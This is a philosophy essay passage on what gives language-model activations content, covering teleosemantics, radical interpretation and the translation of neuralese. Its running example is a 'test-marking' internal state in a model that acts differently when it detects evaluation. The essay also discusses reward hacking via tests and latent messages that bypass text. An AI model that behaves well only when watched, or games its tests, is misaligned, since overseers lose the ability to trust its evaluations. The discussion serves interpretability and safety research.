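Some philosophers of biology already accept selection without reproduction. Justin Garson has argued that it is enough for selection if some items last longer than others because of their effects, as may happen to connections in a developing brain. Gradient descent fits this description. Suppose that, early in training, a faint pattern in the activations slightly improves a network's predictions after multiple-choice questions. Gradient descent will tend to change the weights so that the pattern grows stronger and later layers rely on it more. By the end of training, the pattern is there because of what it did, which is what an etiological function requires.

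Natural selection still differs from gradient descent because it depends on how variants actually fared, whereas gradient descent depends on how a slightly different network would have performed. But the gradient calculation uses the pattern's actual contribution to the network's output on real examples, so the difference seems too small to matter. The difference is even smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

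However, a trained network also contains states that training never selected for. A direction may be a by-product of two useful directions that overlap, much as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping, or it may be left over from the network's random starting weights. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics explains the content of states only where a system already uses them in an organised way. Finding a direction with a probe is not enough to show that it has a function. Researchers would also need evidence that other parts of the network used the direction during training and that training strengthened it as a result.

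### The vector grounding argument

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from people's interpretations of them. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a string of characters but will find only more strings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about vectors and argue that some language models do have states that are about the world.

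On this account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easy to meet because, as Rhee also argues, the world shapes a model's states through what people write.

It is harder to show that the states have the right function, because a language model's immediate job is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function. They distinguish it from ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which a model performs by predicting tokens. Their main argument is about posttraining:

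1. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one.
2. Training makes the preferred answers more probable.
3. States that carry information about the relevant facts help to produce these answers, so training strengthens those states.
4. Carrying this information is therefore the function of those states, and they misrepresent when they get the facts wrong.

A model that sometimes invents facts is no counterexample, since a state can have a function without always performing it.

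Grindrod objects that posttraining is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content does not depend on impressive performance, since many simple organisms have states with content. Biological traits can also change function, as when penguins' wings evolved into flippers that no longer have the function of flight. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that recent selection determines a trait's function. Posttraining could likewise give new functions to states that pretraining built, but only to those it helped to maintain.

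More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network can therefore often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions, so training should favour states that track it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose representation of the board developed because it helped predict legal moves. They accept that games are a special case, because fixed rules determine which moves are legal, while ordinary text is much messier.

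Othello-GPT is good evidence that prediction can give a state a function beyond recording which tokens follow which. It is weaker evidence that prediction can give a state the function of tracking physical things. A computer generated its training games at random, so there were no physical discs, and its states track a position defined by the moves and the rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set up a task about the world, for example by giving the numerical codes for several colours and asking for the code for another. They think the model may then select suitable activations as it works. But the weights don't change during a conversation, so a state's success doesn't make it persist. This looks more like using an existing function than acquiring a new one.

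Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera or a robot body is not enough to give a model content. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody retrains the language model when the robot fails. The robot's successes and failures therefore cannot give the model's states new functions. In a 2026 post about their paper, they name Google's Gemini Robotics as a more interesting case, because its training links what the system perceives to which actions succeed.

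### Truth or the approval of raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also applies teleosemantics to language models but concludes that the activations of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning (further training) redirects these activations toward human beliefs rather than the world.

The claim about pretraining is plausible for simple systems. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, and concludes that the embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. They are also what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. But this analysis does not settle what the later layers of a large network represent, as Othello-GPT shows.

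Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the claim to fine-tuning. They argue that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, even if people sometimes decide which completion counts as correct, so any beliefs the models have are about token statistics. But they overlook why people choose one completion over another. If people choose a completion because it is true, training depends on more than which words usually follow which.

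Whether it depends on truth or only on what people believe is harder to decide. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate their argument with a method called direct preference optimization, which reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^{+}$ is the answer a judge preferred and $y^{-}$ is the one the judge rejected. The model in training assigns an answer probability $p$, and the original model assigned it $p_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. The facts affect the loss only through the judge's choice of $y^{+}$.

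That alone does not refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, since a count of a frog's offspring doesn't refer to flies either. The important difference is that a pellet never feeds a frog, however much it looks like a fly, while a false answer that convinces the judge counts as much as a true one. Suppose judges prefer the true answer in 95 comparisons and a popular falsehood in another five. All 100 comparisons favour states that track what judges accept, but those five work against states that track the truth. What judges accept therefore better explains which states training strengthened.

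The objection succeeds against training that relies only on people's opinions. It doesn't show that models represent only language, because people's beliefs are facts about people rather than about text. Developers also reward models for code that passes automatic tests, and whether it passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Even then, training rewards passing the tests, and code can sometimes pass them without working correctly.

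If the function of a direction that researchers label "true" is to mark what raters would accept, it is working properly when it marks a falsehood that the raters believe. It would then be least useful on questions that people get wrong, where we most need a reliable indicator of truth.

### Structural correspondence

A state can also be related to the world as part of a structural correspondence, in which the relations among internal states mirror the relations among things outside. A rat's brain contains "place cells", each of which is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, rats use this correspondence to plan routes. Language models contain similar patterns, including the match with colours that Piantadosi and Hill cite and directions along which historical events line up by date.

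The standard objection is that with enough states and enough things, we can nearly always find some way to pair them so that their relations match. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, because the match does nothing to explain the frog's success. Williams concludes that a correspondence can provide content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's processing responds to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the external ones.

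There is some evidence that language models respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues identified a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in prompts about other countries, the model's output often shifted toward the right capital, such as Beijing for China, although the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

Whether success depends on the match is harder to establish, because the answer depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Following Shea, Williams argues that training determines the task. Pretraining rewards probable text, so "Warsaw" is a success for a model with only pretraining. Williams counts it as a failure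 for a model that developers have also trained to give answers people judge honest and helpful. But raters who had not heard the news would also prefer "Warsaw", so this case supports the view that such training selects for what raters believe.

A model might also track real capitals as a means of predicting text. To find out, Williams proposes altering the activations so that they match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. The two could differ for Australia, which people may well mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The change that improves the model's performance more would show which correspondence it exploits. Chen and colleagues did part of this test. When they moved activations for city names away from the cities' correct latitude and longitude, the models became worse at naming the right country. They did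 not test altering the match with word statistics, so their result is not yet evidence that the models exploit the match with real locations rather than the match with word statistics.

### Swampman and accidental networks

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk and act just as Davidson did. But it would have no history of selection, so on an etiological theory its states would have no functions and its thoughts would not be about anything.

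Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to networks. They accept that if a network's random initial weights were, by chance, identical to those of a fully trained model, its states would have no content. They also consider a network that goes through pretraining only, but happens to end up with the weights of a model that has had both pretraining and posttraining. Its states would have whatever content pretraining can provide, but none of the content that posttraining gave the other model. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from both networks because its weights result from the original's training.

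Developers would be wrong to treat the accidental network as safer, because it would behave exactly like the trained one, deleting the same files in the same situations. Content that depends on history therefore cannot improve a prediction of behaviour made from the weights. It may still explain why a trained network is so well organised for its tasks, which in the accidental network would be pure luck.

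In an online discussion, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one contributor proposes that Swampman's thoughts have content because we can explain them well by treating them as optimized to match the world. Another replies that this is not teleosemantics, because history no longer determines content. The reply is correct, though the proposal may still be a good theory of a different kind.

Teleosemantics implies that a network that arose by accident would have no content, but this is a minor objection because nobody will ever come across one. It matters more in practice that a state's content depends partly on how the model was trained. Researchers therefore can't determine that content from the weights and activations alone, and companies often keep the training details secret.

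### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system's functions depend on what people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded it only for predicting text. A part of the system then has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system perform its functions.

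The abstract uses Roman concrete to answer the objection that engineers cannot intend anything about parts they don't know exist. Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because that was how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

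This account also allows for misrepresentation, because a part can fail to make its contribution. Its advocate argues that it suits interpretability research better than an account based on training history, since researchers usually want to know how a model performs its current tasks. On this account, the accidental network has content as soon as someone uses it.

The account works less well for the test-marking state. If that state leads a model to behave well only when someone is watching, it contributes nothing to what the model's users want, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, no content. But safety researchers worry most about this case. An account based on training history can assign the state content, because training can strengthen a state that helps a model earn reward in ways its developers never intended.

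### What training selected the test-marking state for

The state could have been selected both for tracking tests and for predicting text, because it could help predict text by tracking tests, just as hearts keep animals alive by pumping blood. If the state did help by tracking something, the question is what it had to track.

Heidari and colleagues found that the state already appears during pretraining, when the model is only learning from text. That text includes exams and benchmarks, and recognizing them helps the model predict what comes next whether or not anyone is testing it. So pretraining cannot have selected the state for tracking whether the model was being tested. It could have selected the state for tracking benchmark formatting, or the kind of text that follows it. It could also have selected a more general concept of testing, since knowing that a character in a story is taking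 an exam helps the model predict the rest of the story.

In posttraining, real graders grade every answer that the model learns from, including its answers to messages that developers have taken from real users. The graders make posttraining look more promising, but the model gets no feedback from ordinary, ungraded use, so a state that distinguished tests from ordinary use would have had no ordinary use to distinguish them from. Being graded is always present, like gravity for the frog, and Millikan leaves such conditions out of a state's content.

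The method of grading varies, however. A script might check one answer for the correct letter, while a rater judges another for helpfulness. Training could easily favour a state that separates these cases, and its content would be something like "a script will check this answer". The state would then be wrong when a student pastes in a homework question. None of the four readings quite captures this content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly "alien", meaning that they do not match human concepts, and this would be a mild example.

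A model could still represent "I am being tested" by combining simpler representations. Many teleosemantic theories apply directly only to simple representations, which can then combine into new ones. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots as horns, but someone could, because the concepts involved have their own histories. A model might likewise combine a concept of testing from pretraining with a way of representing itself that it learned when developers trained it to act as an assistant. The combination would carry the content, so a probe for the test-marking direction alone would not be enough to detect it.

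Researchers with access to a model's training could investigate the direction's function by removing the direction at several stages of training and measuring what gets worse. If the model became worse mainly at predicting exam text, this would support the readings about formatting and about the text that comes next. If it mainly lost reward from automatic graders, this would support the reading "a script will check this answer". If removing the direction made no difference at any stage, the direction would probably be a by-product, and on an etiological theory it would have no content.

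## Radical interpretation: content from the best overall explanation

Radical interpretation starts with a whole agent, whereas the theories so far start with a single state and assign it content based on what it indicates, what it leads to or what training selected it for. On this approach, an agent believes and wants whatever would make the most sense of its behaviour. A model could then believe that it is being tested even if nobody ever finds a direction in its activations for that belief.

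### Gavagai, charity and Karl

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "Look, a rabbit", and checks by pointing to other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why Quine thought such checks could never settle the translation. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit, so "gavagai" could refer to either. The translator could point to an ear and a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but the words that seem to mean "the same as" could mean "part of the same rabbit as". Quine allowed as evidence only what the speaker would agree to or reject, and in what circumstances. Since this evidence fits both translations, he concluded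 that there is no fact about which is correct.

Davidson let the interpreter know a little more: which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither seems unable to work out either one. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is broadly rational and mostly believes what we would. If a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain, and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson thought that interpretation is impossible without charity. The interpreter can still attribute false beliefs, because attributing a mistake sometimes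 makes better sense of what a person does.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his internal parts, his history and what would cause what in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis was not proposing a practical method. He wanted to know "how do the facts determine these facts?" His answer was that Karl's attitudes and meanings are the ones that best fit our common-sense principles about people, of which he listed six:

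- Karl believes roughly what we would believe if we had had his evidence and training, and we can make similar sense of his desires (charity).
- His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does (rationalization).
- He and the people he talks to generally try to say what is true, and expect the same of one another (truthfulness).
- His language follows a finite and preferably simple set of rules (generativity).
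- What he says normally reflects what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive (manifestation).
- His attitudes are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours (triangle).

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes before his language, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among many. On this approach, a language model's output "this looks like a test" is only one piece of evidence about what the model believes.

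Daniel Dennett asked what we have to assume about a system to predict its behaviour. We can predict what a pot on a stove will do from the laws of physics, and what an alarm clock will do by assuming it will work as designed. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's move is usually to assume that it wants to win and will choose sensibly. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way has beliefs and desires.

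Chalmers adds a version for computers in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts. The eventual aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For example, the log might record that the system has the goal of winning a chess game and judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win it. Researchers come close to having complete computational knowledge of a network, whereas nobody has complete physical knowledge of a person like Karl.

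These projects allow different evidence:

| Interpreter | Permitted evidence |
|---|---|
| Quine | What the speaker would agree to or reject, and in what circumstances |
| Davidson | Which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances |
| Dennett | Observable behaviour, including dealings with the surroundings |
| Lewis | All physical facts, including internal parts, history, and causes and effects |
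| Chalmers | The network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment |

Lewis lets the interpreter use facts about Karl's brain, but the six principles hardly rely on them. Rationalization concerns how Karl's body moves, charity concerns the evidence he has had, and manifestation concerns what he would say. An interpreter who knew what every neuron was doing would still need a reason to connect a particular neuron with a particular belief.

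### From the agent to the activation

All of these theories assign attitudes to agents, so they don't directly give content to an activation. Suppose a chatbot defines technical terms, gives more examples and avoids equations when answering a user. The best explanation may be that it believes the user is a beginner. But separate mechanisms, each responding to a different cue, might produce these behaviours. The chatbot would then have the belief without any single state that represents the user as a beginner. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept this consequence and hold that a system can have beliefs because of patterns in its overall behaviour, without a particular internal state for each belief.

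Giving content to an activation therefore requires a further argument. The simplest argument, that a state means whatever the agent believes when the state is active, would give content to too many states. A state that only recognizes lettered answer options might be active whenever a model believes it is being tested, because the options help cause the belief. A state that only prepares the model to print the word "test" might also be active then, because the belief causes that state.

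In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) argued that a better way to assign attitudes to physical states is to interpret a whole kind of system rather than one individual. He compared this to a mass-produced calculator, where a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its causal role in calculators of that model. Likewise, a brain state could be the belief that one is a fool because of the role it plays in most people.

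We can adapt this idea to activations. A state means that *p* if three conditions hold:

1. The best interpretation of the agent says that it believes *p* in a range of situations.
2. The state is active in those situations, including ones in which *p* is false.
3. The state helps cause the behaviour that the belief explains, and altering it changes that behaviour in the way a change of belief would.

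The third condition excludes the state that prepares the model to print "test", because altering that state would change only one word. The condition also excludes a state that affects all behaviour equally, such as one needed for grammatical English. Othello-GPT's board representation does well on this condition, because altering it changed the network's predictions in the way a changed belief about the board would. It is less clear that Othello-GPT meets the first condition, since a network that only lists legal moves gives us little reason to attribute desires to it.

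Lewis says that if a defect in one calculator changes what the state does, the state still stands for that number, because it does in calculators of that model generally. Similarly, if further training disconnects the test-marking state from behaviour in one copy of a model, we could say that the state still means what it means in the other copies. But Lewis requires such cases to be exceptions. If developers retrain every copy, it is unclear whether the relevant kind is the original model or the new one, and Lewis accepts that this can leave content indeterminate.

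### Why probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model is not enough to find out what it believes. Researchers usually search for an internal state that meets a list of conditions for belief, such as being accurate and guiding output. Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief.

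The main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says, and it has to fit with other things the lawyer accepts. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief depends on evidence and stays much the same across contexts. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the agent does, which a probe that separates true sentences from false ones does not do.

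Friedman and Duede also use an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realized that whole-body signals are mainly for communication, and that prey produce signals that cover a much smaller area. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who don't know what a model does in realistic situations may not know which internal mechanisms to look for.

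We can also answer some practical questions from a model's behaviour without settling what it believes. Friedman and Duede cite a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. These shifts are a reason to be careful about relying on a model late in a long conversation, whether or not its "views" are beliefs.

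The argument shows that a probe result alone doesn't justify attributing a belief, but it doesn't show that behaviour is enough. Friedman and Duede mention that models may behave differently when they detect observation, so researchers can't rely on tests alone to learn how a model acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. Records of ordinary use help, but they may contain few of the dangerous situations that tests are designed to create. Researchers could instead run tests while suppressing the internal state that marks a situation as a test, but they would need evidence from behaviour to know what they had suppressed. Behavioural and internal evidence therefore depend on each other.

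### Reassigning every referent

Even with all the evidence, several interpretations might fit equally well. Hilary Putnam gave a general argument for this, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that three conversations, *a*, *b* and *c*, took place in that order, and that only *a* was a test. A simple language has a name for each conversation and the phrases "is a test" and "came before". We can shift every referent along by one, so that whatever was about *a* is now about *b*, whatever was about *b* is about *c*, and whatever was about *c* is about *a*:

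| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | *a* | *b* |
| "Beta" | *b* | *c* |
| "Gamma" | *c* | *a* |
| "is a test" | true of *a* | true of *b* |
| "came before" | true of *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, *b* and *c* | true of *b* and *c*, *b* and *a*, *c* and *a* |

"Alpha is a test" is true on both interpretations. On the shifted one, "Alpha" refers to *b*, but "is a test" is now true of *b*. "Gamma is a test" is false on both, and "Beta came before Gamma" is true on both. In general, if $\pi$ is the shift and $F$ is the set of things a predicate is true of, then

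$$x \in F \iff \pi(x) \in \pi(F).$$

The same holds for relations, and for sentences about "something" or "everything", because the shift neither adds nor removes any conversations. So every sentence keeps its truth value even though every referent has changed. The same procedure works for any language and for any network states we treat like sentences. Putnam argued that even fixing the truth conditions of whole sentences would not determine what their words refer to.

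We might reply that "Alpha" refers to whichever conversation caused people to start using the name. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret the word "caused" too. But a causal link between a name and a conversation could fix what the name refers to even if nobody described the link.

Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. All green things resemble one another, but things that are "grue", or green until a certain date and blue afterwards, do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that a word refers to the most natural of the properties that fit its use, so "green" means green rather than grue. This reply works well against strange interpretations like the shifted one, but it helps less with the test-marking state, because being a test, being artificial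 and having benchmark formatting are all fairly ordinary properties. If anything, benchmark formatting is the most uniform of them, so a preference for natural properties might favour the reading that matters least for safety.

Another reply is that an interpretation has to make the agent rational. Davidson imagined interpreting "Rome" as referring to an area 100 miles south of Rome. If we interpret a woman who buys a ticket to Rome as wanting to visit that area, her purchase makes no sense. A defender of the strange interpretation could also reinterpret "visit" as "visit the place 100 miles north of", so that she wants to go to Rome. This interpretation agrees with ours about what would satisfy her desire and differs only about what each part of her thought refers to. Requiring rationality therefore rules out the interpretations that would lead us to make bad predictions, and the remaining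 ones are mostly harmless.

Davidson accepted that this harmless indeterminacy remains. He compared it to measuring temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, which doesn't make temperature unreal. Dennett also expected that different interpretations could predict behaviour equally well. Lewis was willing to accept indeterminacy about the parts of sentences, and about confused cases such as the desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If someone proved that two such interpretations fit all the known constraints, he wrote, that would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

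Davidson describes a kind of indeterminacy that is more relevant to the test-marking state. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". Either she means green and has a true belief, or she means blue and has a false one. Similarly, if the state is strongly active on a student's homework question, either it means "I am being tested" and is wrong, or it means "this text has benchmark formatting" and is right. We can use the public meanings of English words to choose between readings of a printed sentence, but an activation has no public meaning, so we have to look at what else the agent does.

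### New names

Lederman and Mahowald argue that some of what language models do is hard to explain unless models have intentions. They first defend the view that models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without having any beliefs or desires. They argue that even a new sentence can have derived meaning, because its words come from human text and training makes the model reliably combine words in ways people can understand.

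Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a new name for a historical figure of its choice and give some facts about that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data used it for him. In another task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

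They then consider whether human intentions could give these names their reference in some other way, and reject four possibilities:

- Feedback from human raters cannot explain it, because models without such feedback also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The makers' intentions cannot explain it, because two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
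- The user's intentions cannot explain it, because a random process might happen to produce the same prompt.
- The reader's understanding is more promising, but it seems to make meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to croak something that sounded like "rain" before rainy nights, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be the English word "rain".

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If models have such intentions, the new names are easy to explain. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the examples are some evidence that models have intentions, though they have some sympathy for the view that the new names do not refer.

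The example is weaker than it looks because most of the description also fits Robespierre's colleagues Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the same committee and died in the same purge. If the model chose "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre in particular, something other than a reader's guess must have singled him out. Researchers could look for a state tied to Robespierre's name before the new name appears, and check whether replacing it with one for Saint-Just changes the facts that follow. Finding a state with this effect would make the case for an intention much stronger. Otherwise, the model may have produced a description that fits several people without choosing any of them.

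### Does interpretation find minds everywhere?

A common objection to these theories is that they attribute minds too freely. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, and people readily see minds in simple chatbots such as ELIZA, from the 1960s. If a useful story about something's beliefs and desires were enough for it to have them, apples and ELIZA would have beliefs and desires.

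Lederman and Mahowald reply that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires must be accurate, apply in a wide range of circumstances and make predictions easy to derive. The apple's "desire" fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has it. Treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs and desires to it, even though it might fool someone for an hour. Language models do better by these standards. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes what we told it, but very hard to predict from the weights.

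The reply works for apples, but it works for ELIZA only because ELIZA makes mistakes. If only behaviour mattered, an impossibly large table of stored responses that never made a mistake would count as having beliefs. Lewis's interpreter could see that it was only a table, but none of Lewis's six principles makes that relevant to whether it has beliefs.

A more realistic alternative is that the language model is imitating someone who believes that Lu is a professor. This explanation gives the same predictions just as easily, because we derive them from our understanding of people. To tell belief from imitation, we would need cases where they lead to different behaviour, such as long tasks in which the model has to use the information to achieve something rather than write what a person would write.

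Such evidence may also support attributing beliefs only in a thin sense. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on many views, spiders and fish have beliefs too, and that their argument does not require models to be conscious or intelligent.

### What would earn "it believes it is being tested"

We cannot attribute a belief without also attributing desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if your beliefs were true. The same action can therefore fit very different combinations of beliefs and desires.

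Suppose a model checks for a backup before deleting a file. Assume that checking costs it $c$, that failing a test would cost it $g$, that deleting without checking would certainly fail a test, and that nothing else matters to it. If it gives probability $p$ to being tested, Lewis's rationalization principle says that it should check when

$$p\,g > c.$$

If $c$ is 5, a model that thinks a test is 90% likely and would lose 10 points should check, since its expected loss is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. But so should a model that thinks a test is only 10% likely and would lose 90 points, since $0.1 \times 90 = 9$. To tell them apart, we could let each model leave one of two equally useful notes, where the first is useful only if the model is being tested and the second only if it is not. The model that thinks a test is likely should leave the first note, and the other model should leave the second.

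One choice would still be weak evidence for the belief. The belief becomes a good explanation when it predicts many different things the model does. If a model believes it is being tested and wants to pass, it should look for clues about how graders will score it, worry less about harming the customers in the scenario, and change its behaviour when it gets good evidence that the customers are real. A model that believes only that the scenario is invented should also worry less about the customers, but it has no reason to look for graders. If formatting merely triggers a habit of caution, the caution should continue when the model learns that the test is over. Researchers could check these predictions by varying what Friedman and Duede list as a model's context, such as its instructions, tools and the earlier conversation.

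The experiments by Heidari and colleagues do not meet this standard, because they compared their direction with only one behaviour, whether an answer showed awareness of a test. That leaves open whether the models would act on the information in other ways.

The agent also has to be stable enough for an interpretation to work. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. One reply it considers is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, the "I" in the belief "I am being tested" would refer to the agent whose behaviour the belief explains, which exists only in the current conversation.

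Radical interpretation also explains how a model could have a belief about testing even though its activations can never track tests better than its input text does. If researchers test a model by replaying a real user's request that happens to look like a test, the model has the same evidence both times, so the principle of charity supports attributing the same belief to it. If the best explanation of its behaviour is that it believes it is being tested, that belief is true in the replay and false in the original. The belief is about testing because attributing it makes sense of the model's behaviour, so it doesn't need to correlate perfectly with tests.

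Even if we were justified in attributing the belief to a model, we would still need to justify the label on the test-marking direction. If the label is right, suppressing the direction should make the model stop looking for graders, take more care with the customers and choose the other note, all in the same experiment. If suppression only makes the model mention tests less often, the direction may have more to do with what the model says than with what it believes.

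## Translating latent messages and activations into English

Like a radical interpreter, anyone who tries to translate a network's internal vectors into English starts without a dictionary or example translations, because nobody speaks both languages. Researchers have still built programs that translate vectors. Each program needs a test of what makes a translation good, and most of these tests depend on an assumption about what gives a vector its content.

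### Two cars at an intersection

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied latent messages, the vectors that one network passes to another. In one game, two networks each drive a car across an intersection without seeing the other's car. At every step, each network sends the other a list of 64 numbers. Training rewards the networks for reaching their goals without a collision, but it doesn't determine what the numbers stand for. Each network might send its car's exact coordinates, or only signal when the car enters and leaves the intersection. Andreas and colleagues called such a code "neuralese".

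Some language models use latent messages too. Huginn, a research model from 2025, can run the same block of layers many times before it produces a token, which lets it do extra reasoning without writing it down. With Cache-to-Cache, also from 2025, one language model passes its stored internal vectors to another instead of text. Even in an ordinary language model, each activation is a kind of message from earlier layers to later ones.

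The simplest way to translate a neuralese message is to find the phrase that people use most often in the same situation. But people and networks may communicate different information in the same situation. If human drivers usually type "hi" at a point where the networks exchange coordinates, this method will translate the coordinates as "hi".

Andreas and colleagues therefore wanted to match messages by meaning, and they considered two definitions of meaning. A message's meaning could be the belief it gives the listener about the speaker's situation, or it could be the action it leads the listener to take. If $z$ is the message, $x_a$ the speaker's situation, $x_b$ the listener's situation and $u_b$ the listener's action, the two definitions are

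$$p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(u_b \mid z, x_b).$$

These definitions can require opposite translations. In an example from the paper, one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, including "hexagon", and another has only the words "few" and "many", for shapes with few or many sides. The speaker sees one shape, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. To fill in the details, suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a small pentagon and a large hexagon.

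If we translate "hexagon" as "many", the listener correctly believes that the shape has many sides but can't tell which lever to pull, because the shape could be the small pentagon or the large hexagon. If we translate it as "few", the listener pulls the correct lever but falsely believes that the shape is the triangle.

Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs, because they wanted to help people understand the networks as well as work with them. They scored a phrase $z_h$ as a translation of a neuralese message $z_r$ by how far apart the two resulting beliefs are on average, and picked the phrase with the lowest score:

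$$q(z_r, z_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(x_a \mid z_r, x_b)\,\big\|\,p(x_a \mid z_h, x_b)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{tr}(z_r) = \arg\min_{z_h}\, q(z_r, z_h)$$

They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can cost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its belief. If $q$ is at most $D$, then

$$\text{reward with translation} \;\geq\; \text{reward with a shared language} - \sqrt{2D}.$$

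The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the probabilities in the two beliefs differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average. The listener can therefore underrate the best action by at most that much and overrate the action it takes by at most that much too, so its loss is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$. If $D$ is 0.005, for example, the loss is at most 0.1.

The guarantee is useful only when the second language has a close equivalent. In the hexagon example, "hexagon" leaves one possible shape and "many" leaves two equally likely ones, so $D$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The limit is then about 1.18, more than the whole reward, so it guarantees nothing.

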